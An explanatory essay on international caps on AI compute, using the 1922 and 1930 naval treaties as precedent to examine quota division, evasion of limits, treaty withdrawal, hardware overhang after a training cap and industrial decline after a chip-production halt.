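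## Do governments keep a cap as its cost rises, and what follows when it ends?

Even a cap that inspectors can enforce will end if an important government stops wanting it. The closest precedent is a pair of naval treaties, from 1922 and 1930, in which rival states limited ships that took years to build. The treaties stopped most battleship construction for about 15 years, until Japan decided that its share was too small. After an AI cap ended, developers could use a large stock of new chips within months if governments had limited only training, but the industry might need years to recover if they had let chip factories close.

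### Who pays for a cap and who gains

Companies give up more each year that a cap stays in place. The world's AI compute recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that growth would otherwise have continued, a cap that froze the total would after one year leave the world with 38% of the compute it could have had, and after three years with less than 6%.

A cap might increase chipmakers' revenue. If the elasticity of demand is 0.5, a 20% cut in supply raises buyers' total spending by a quarter. Nvidia's latest quarterly data-centre sales were $107.6 billion, so an increase of that size would add $27 billion. At an elasticity of 2, its sales would instead fall by about $11 billion. Owners of existing chips would also gain, because scarcity would let them charge more rent. These companies might defend a production quota, as Japanese memory makers came to do in the 1980s. A government that auctioned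 the right to make chips would lose revenue if the cap ended.

A cap would hurt developers that need more chips, toolmakers, and customers who pay higher prices. AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and resistance from President Trump as obstacles to a slowdown, even though the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI had just called for one.

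Fear of falling behind a rival may be the strongest pressure on a government to end a cap. The Washington Free Beacon opinion article *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that a US ban on new AI computing capacity would let other countries overtake American companies. It also says a treaty probably wouldn't help, because four countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But India, Pakistan and Israel never signed that treaty, and Israel probably already had nuclear weapons. North Korea did sign, and announced its withdrawal in 2003. These cases suggest that a treaty doesn't restrain countries outside it, but they are weaker evidence that its members usually break it.

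### Dividing the quotas

The easiest way to divide a cap among countries is by the computing capacity each already has, which suits the leaders because it preserves their lead. AP reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic compares limits on AI with Cold War treaties that capped missiles but let each side keep its deterrent. Countries that are catching up see this arrangement as a way to keep them behind. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that a few powerful companies in one country would set the speed limit for everyone.

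The United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022, and China about 10%. Suppose China would consent to a cap only if its allocation were 60% as large as the US allocation, the ratio Japan accepted for its battleships in 1922. If the world total stayed at 100 and other countries kept their 18, the US allocation would have to fall from 72 to 51, while China's rose from 10 to 31. If the United States kept its 72, China's allocation would have to rise to 43, which would raise the total cap by a third, to 133.

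China would also compare its quota with what it expected to build. Huawei's output of AI computing power is less than 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, but in an optimistic scenario it could reach more than half of Nvidia's present output by 2030. A quota based on 2026 production would require China to give up that growth. But Nvidia's output would stop growing too, which could greatly benefit China as the weaker side.

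Japan's chief delegate in 1922, Katō Tomosaburō, thought limits could favour Japan because the Americans would have to shrink their own fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. In hindsight they did, according to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018), because Japan received far more tonnage than its economy could have supported in an open race. Many Japanese officers nevertheless saw the ratio as an insult. A generous quota can therefore still cause resentment if the country that receives it compares itself with the leader instead of with what it would have had without the quota.

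### The naval treaties

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan planned large new fleets that they could hardly afford. In November 1921 the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed a ten-year halt in building capital ships (battleships and the faster battlecruisers). He also wanted to scrap many existing ships and set a fixed ratio between the fleets. Britain and Japan welcomed the halt but objected to the ratio, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

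The final treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). The Japanese navy had wanted 70% of the American figure and got 60%. As part of the bargain, the three largest powers agreed not to build new bases or fortifications across much of the Pacific, which made Japan safer from attack. France had asked for 350,000 tons and accepted half after winning concessions on cruisers and submarines.

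Governments also argued about unfinished ships, as they would about unfinished chip factories. Japan insisted on keeping its newest battleship, the Mutsu, which schoolchildren had helped pay for. The United States and Britain then won permission to complete or build two modern ships each. Even so, the United States gave up 30 existing or planned capital ships, Britain 23 and Japan 17. Each navy had six months after the treaty took effect to make these ships unusable, for example by removing their guns, and another year to finish scrapping them.

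The treaty covered every major naval power, because the peace settlement had already disarmed Germany. It also blocked an obvious route for leakage by barring members from building oversized warships for other countries or transferring their own warships to foreign navies.

The halt was due to end in 1931, but in Article 1 of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, signed in London in 1930, the members agreed not to lay down replacement capital ships through 1936. France and Italy could still build a few ships that the first treaty had allowed them.

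Keeping to the naval treaty limits was easy at first because governments wanted to save money. *Introductory*, the opening chapter of Britain's official history of war production, shows that Britain built even less than the treaties allowed. Under its 1930s building plans, the navy would still have been 60,000 tons below its destroyer limit and 40,000 tons below its submarine limit at the end of 1936. A battleship costs its owner money every year, but an AI chip can earn money, so companies would push against an AI cap as soon as it took effect.

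### Building what the treaties did not limit

The 1922 treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit the number of cruisers. Navies treated this maximum as the standard size and began a new race to build cruisers. A conference in Geneva failed to stop the race in 1927, and the 1930 treaty set limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the three largest navies.

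Article 8 of that treaty created a new gap by exempting all surface warships of 600 tons or less, so Italy, Japan, France and Britain designed small warships to fit. The 1922 treaty hadn't counted aircraft carriers under 10,000 tons, and Japan had planned the carrier Ryūjō to come in below that size. The 1930 treaty ended that exemption by redefining a carrier as any warship built to operate aircraft, whatever its size.

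Negotiators therefore needed eight years to close the first large gap. Negotiators of an AI cap would have to close gaps much faster, because chipmakers can redesign a product sooner than a navy can design and build a class of cruisers. Nvidia has already designed one chip to fit under US export limits.

Some members also broke the rules. Italy built battleships of more than 40,000 tons and declared that they were within the 35,000-ton limit. Other governments could easily count foreign battleships, but it was harder to tell how much each one weighed. Counting AI chips without testing their performance would similarly allow governments to understate how powerful their chips are.

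### Why Japan left, and what replaced the limits

The 1922 treaty was to stay in force at least until the end of 1936, and any member could end it then by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, just before the deadline for ending it in 1936. By then Japan had seized Manchuria, and officers who opposed the ratio had gained influence. Japan walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936.

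Battleship building in Europe also made the limits harder to keep. According to Naval Gazing (2019), Italy laid down two battleships in 1934, and France responded with one in 1935. Germany had started a battleship before Britain agreed in 1935 to let it rearm at sea. France argued that it did not have to respect its own limits if Britain was willing to set aside Germany's.

Britain, France and the United States signed a third naval treaty in 1936 without Japan or Italy. It reduced the maximum gun size to 14 inches but let members return to 16 inches if either absent power refused the limit. Members could also abandon other limits when an outsider exceeded them, and in 1938 they raised the maximum battleship size from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. Such clauses make it safer to join a cap that some rivals have not joined, but they also let one outsider loosen the cap for every member.

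### How long rebuilding took

Battleships needed thick armour plate, which had few other uses. British factories could make 60,000 tons of it a year at the end of the First World War. After the treaty, capacity fell to about 3,500 tons, according to *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, the next chapter of the official history.

Britain had tried to keep more of this industry alive, but only three makers stayed in the business. A member of Parliament said in 1926 that the country had five armour plants when one could meet its needs until 1931, and the navy minister, William Bridgeman, confirmed that the government was taking steps to preserve them (Hansard, 1926). A week later Bridgeman told the House that each maker had received a share of the orders, at prices that allowed for the higher cost of small batches, according to Hansard. When another member objected to the expense, Bridgeman replied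 that the country was lucky to retain such an important industry (Hansard, 1927).

After 1931 the British navy expected to need more armour, so it subsidised plants to make another 18,000 tons a year. Some of that capacity was still unavailable at the end of 1937. Britain ordered more plant in 1936 and 1938, and bought over 12,500 tons of armour from Czechoslovakia. By mid-1938 its factories could have increased output to about 62,000 tons a year in wartime, slightly more than in 1918. But some of the capacity approved that year did not operate fully until well into the Second World War. Britain had adopted its first full rearmament programme around the start of 1936, so parts of the recovery took at least four years.

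By then armour was no longer the main problem. Gun mountings, the machinery that holds and turns a ship's guns, were at least three months late by early 1938, mainly because skilled workers were scarce. The navy had to reschedule its whole building programme around the mountings. Equipment for aiming the guns was also in short supply, although Britain increased the number of firms making it from four to 28 in about three years. *Planning and Profits*, a history of British naval arms makers, describes shortages of skills, plant, large guns and armour in 1937.

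The treaties were only one cause of these delays. A long depression in shipbuilding had halved the industry's workforce since the early 1920s, and the government restricted military spending until 1938. The British case still suggests that restarting one part of an industry is not enough to restore production. Even with working fabs, a chip industry could have to wait for memory makers, toolmakers or experienced engineers.

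### How agreements end

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed past agreements on weapons and the environment to see how an AI cap might end. None set conditions for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose, and they mostly covered how a dissatisfied member could leave. The table adds a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives as an example of a treaty that ended even though it had no time limit.

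| Agreement | Planned duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | Ended then, after Japan gave notice |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years at first | Still in force, but North Korea announced its withdrawal |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | Unlimited | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
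| New START, 2010 | 10 years, plus up to 5 | Russia suspended its participation before the treaty expired |

The two treaties of unlimited duration that ended lasted about 30 years each, twice as long as the naval treaty. But this didn't prevent either superpower from leaving once it wanted to. Finke expects governments to change their minds about AI faster than about most other subjects, and thinks they are more likely to break an agreement that offers no plausible way out.

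Finke recommends a five-year cap on training compute. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the cap for two years or end it. A member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

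Good conditions for lifting a cap are hard to write because they should track the real danger, which is difficult to measure. Governments could wait for a panel of experts to agree that development was safe, but they might not trust its judgment. They could instead require a period without serious AI incidents, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents on purpose. A safe record with weaker systems would also be poor evidence about stronger ones. Companies would try to meet any condition, whether or not doing so made AI safer. Finke would therefore leave the details until governments know more.

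The four-month notice period is based on how long the fastest large data centre so far took to build. Finke reasons that if a country outside the agreement had enough chips to match the cap and was building a data centre to run them, members would need to leave quickly enough to stay ahead. But a short notice period gives the remaining members little warning when one of them leaves. A leading model now takes about four months to train, so a member that prepared secretly could have a new one within eight months of giving notice. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

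### Preparing for a known end date

If developers are confident that a cap will end on schedule, they can spend its last years preparing. Finke warns that governments might have to extend the restrictions to these preparations, which would make the agreement harder to enforce.

How early companies start building depends on how long construction takes. Suppose a production quota lasts five years and lets companies build factories but not use them. A company that needs four and a half years to build a fab in a new country would start six months into the quota, to be ready when it ends. A company building beside its existing fabs would start after about three years, and a data-centre company could wait until the final year. The quota would limit chip output for five years but delay the first company's construction by only six months.

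A fixed end date also discourages investors outside the cap, which reduces one threat to it, but increases the output that members can release when the cap ends.

Preparing for the end of a cap is risky if governments might extend it. British armour makers kept their plants for a revival they expected in 1931, but the 1930 treaty postponed it by more than five years. Preparing a design costs much less than keeping a factory idle. The United States designed its North Carolina class of battleships for the 14-inch guns of the 1936 treaty, but made 16-inch guns easy to fit. When Japan rejected the 14-inch limit, the Americans fitted the larger guns. Britain kept 14-inch guns on its new ships because a redesign would have delayed them by 18 months. Chip designers could likewise prepare products for the end of a cap, and inspectors would find design files much harder to detect than a fab.

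### After a cap on training

If governments limit training but let companies keep buying chips to serve customers, developers accumulate computing power that they are barred from using for large training runs, which is called hardware overhang. Suppose the cap lasts five years and the compute available for the largest run grows 2.6-fold a year. When the cap ends, developers could increase the size of a run about 119-fold. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year because companies had less reason to buy chips, the increase would be about 8-fold.

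Better methods would add little to this jump under a FLOP threshold, because developers would already have used them in permitted runs. Under a limit on capability or pretraining loss, however, researchers could keep finding better methods but couldn't use them to train a more capable model, so both hardware and methods would build up. If methods improved threefold a year, the possible jump after five years, including hardware growth, would be about 29,000-fold in effective compute.

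Without a cap, developers would have spread that growth over five years. After a cap ends, they might cover much of it in a single training run of four to six months, though engineers would probably need several attempts to make such a large increase work.

Governments could prevent the sudden jump by raising the threshold in steps, as Finke suggests. If they raised it tenfold a year while hardware kept growing 2.6-fold, developers would use up the 119-fold overhang in about three and a half years. At only 2.6-fold a year, the overhang would never shrink. A gradual end works only if countries stay in the agreement throughout, while each step makes the remaining limits matter less.

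### After a halt in chip production

A halt in production has the opposite effect, because chips wear out and the industry may lose factories and skilled workers. Suppose production stops for four years after growing 2.5-fold a year, and each chip lasts five years. If the stock was 100 when production stopped, 61 remains when the ban ends, which is about what the factories made in their last year before the ban. The table shows what happens if the factories return to that rate at once, or after four and a half years of rebuilding.

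| | Factories kept ready | Factories and skills lost |
|---|---|---|
| Stock when the ban ends | 61 | 61 |
| Stock one year later | 61 | 0 |
| Volume production resumes | At once | After 4.5 years |
| Stock returns to 100 | After about 20 months | After about 6 years |

In the second case, the rule lasts four years, but computing power stays below its starting level for about ten. Much of the restraint would come after the agreement had ended, when no member could cheat on it. Governments would also lose existing AI services for several years, which would give them a strong reason to end the halt sooner or to pay for idle factories, as Britain paid its armour makers.

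A quota that only froze output would cause no such delay, because the factories would still be running. Even after a full halt, designers might have better chips ready. If they had kept improving performance 1.6-fold a year, a chip made after four years would be more than six times as fast, and restarted factories could restore the old stock of computing capacity within months. But much of that improvement depends on new manufacturing processes, which engineers could hardly perfect without making chips.

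### Is overhang a reason not to pause?

Opponents of a pause argue that it may make AI development less safe. If capabilities jump when the pause ends, safety researchers have less time to study each new generation of models, and society has less time to adjust. These opponents would rather let developers use new chips as they arrive.

In December 2023, AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched 21 case studies and a database with 135 entries, several hundred graphs in all, for a technology that paused for outside reasons and then caught up quickly.

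The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped record attempts in 1939, and apart from a new record in 1947 there was little progress until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Once drivers put them in cars, speeds rose rapidly for two years, though not quite to the old trend. Optical cables and particle accelerators also had pauses followed by rapid gains, but technical problems caused those pauses. Alcohol was a poor match too. Americans drank less after Prohibition ended in 1933 than before it began, which doesn't suggest that drink suddenly became much cheaper.

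AI Impacts gives several reasons why overhang is rare. Governments often extend temporary bans, since the groups that won the ban still exist and its opponents may have lost money and influence. When a ban ends, some restrictions usually remain. For example, scientists paused experiments that combined DNA from different organisms in 1974, then resumed them in 1975 under strict guidelines. A ban can also drive away investors and talented people, who may be slow to return. A pause also reduces demand for the technology's main input, which then improves more slowly.

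The naval treaties fit that last explanation. Armour had few uses besides warships, so the halt shrank the armour industry and left Britain with a shortage instead of an overhang. A halt in AI chip production would probably have the same effect. A training cap might not, because companies could still buy chips to run models for customers. A reader similarly suggests in a reply on AI Impacts that compute may be the main limit on AI and will keep getting cheaper during a pause, whereas most other technologies depend more on research into the technology itself.

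Governments are also less likely to extend an international cap than a domestic ban. The political groups that support a ban can defend it at home, but they have no vote in a rival country, whose withdrawal can end an international cap. Japan's departure ended the naval limits even though Britain and the United States wanted to keep them.

AI Impacts concludes that overhang is plausible but should not be the default expectation. Its search of historical cases is weak evidence about a training cap, since few past bans let the main input keep growing as fast as computing capacity does. Even a full catch-up would only return AI to roughly the level it would have reached without the pause. A pause followed by a catch-up gives researchers more time before the next generation of models but less time with each generation after that. A pause is worth more if researchers can make progress on safety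 using existing models, and less if they need stronger models to learn what goes wrong.
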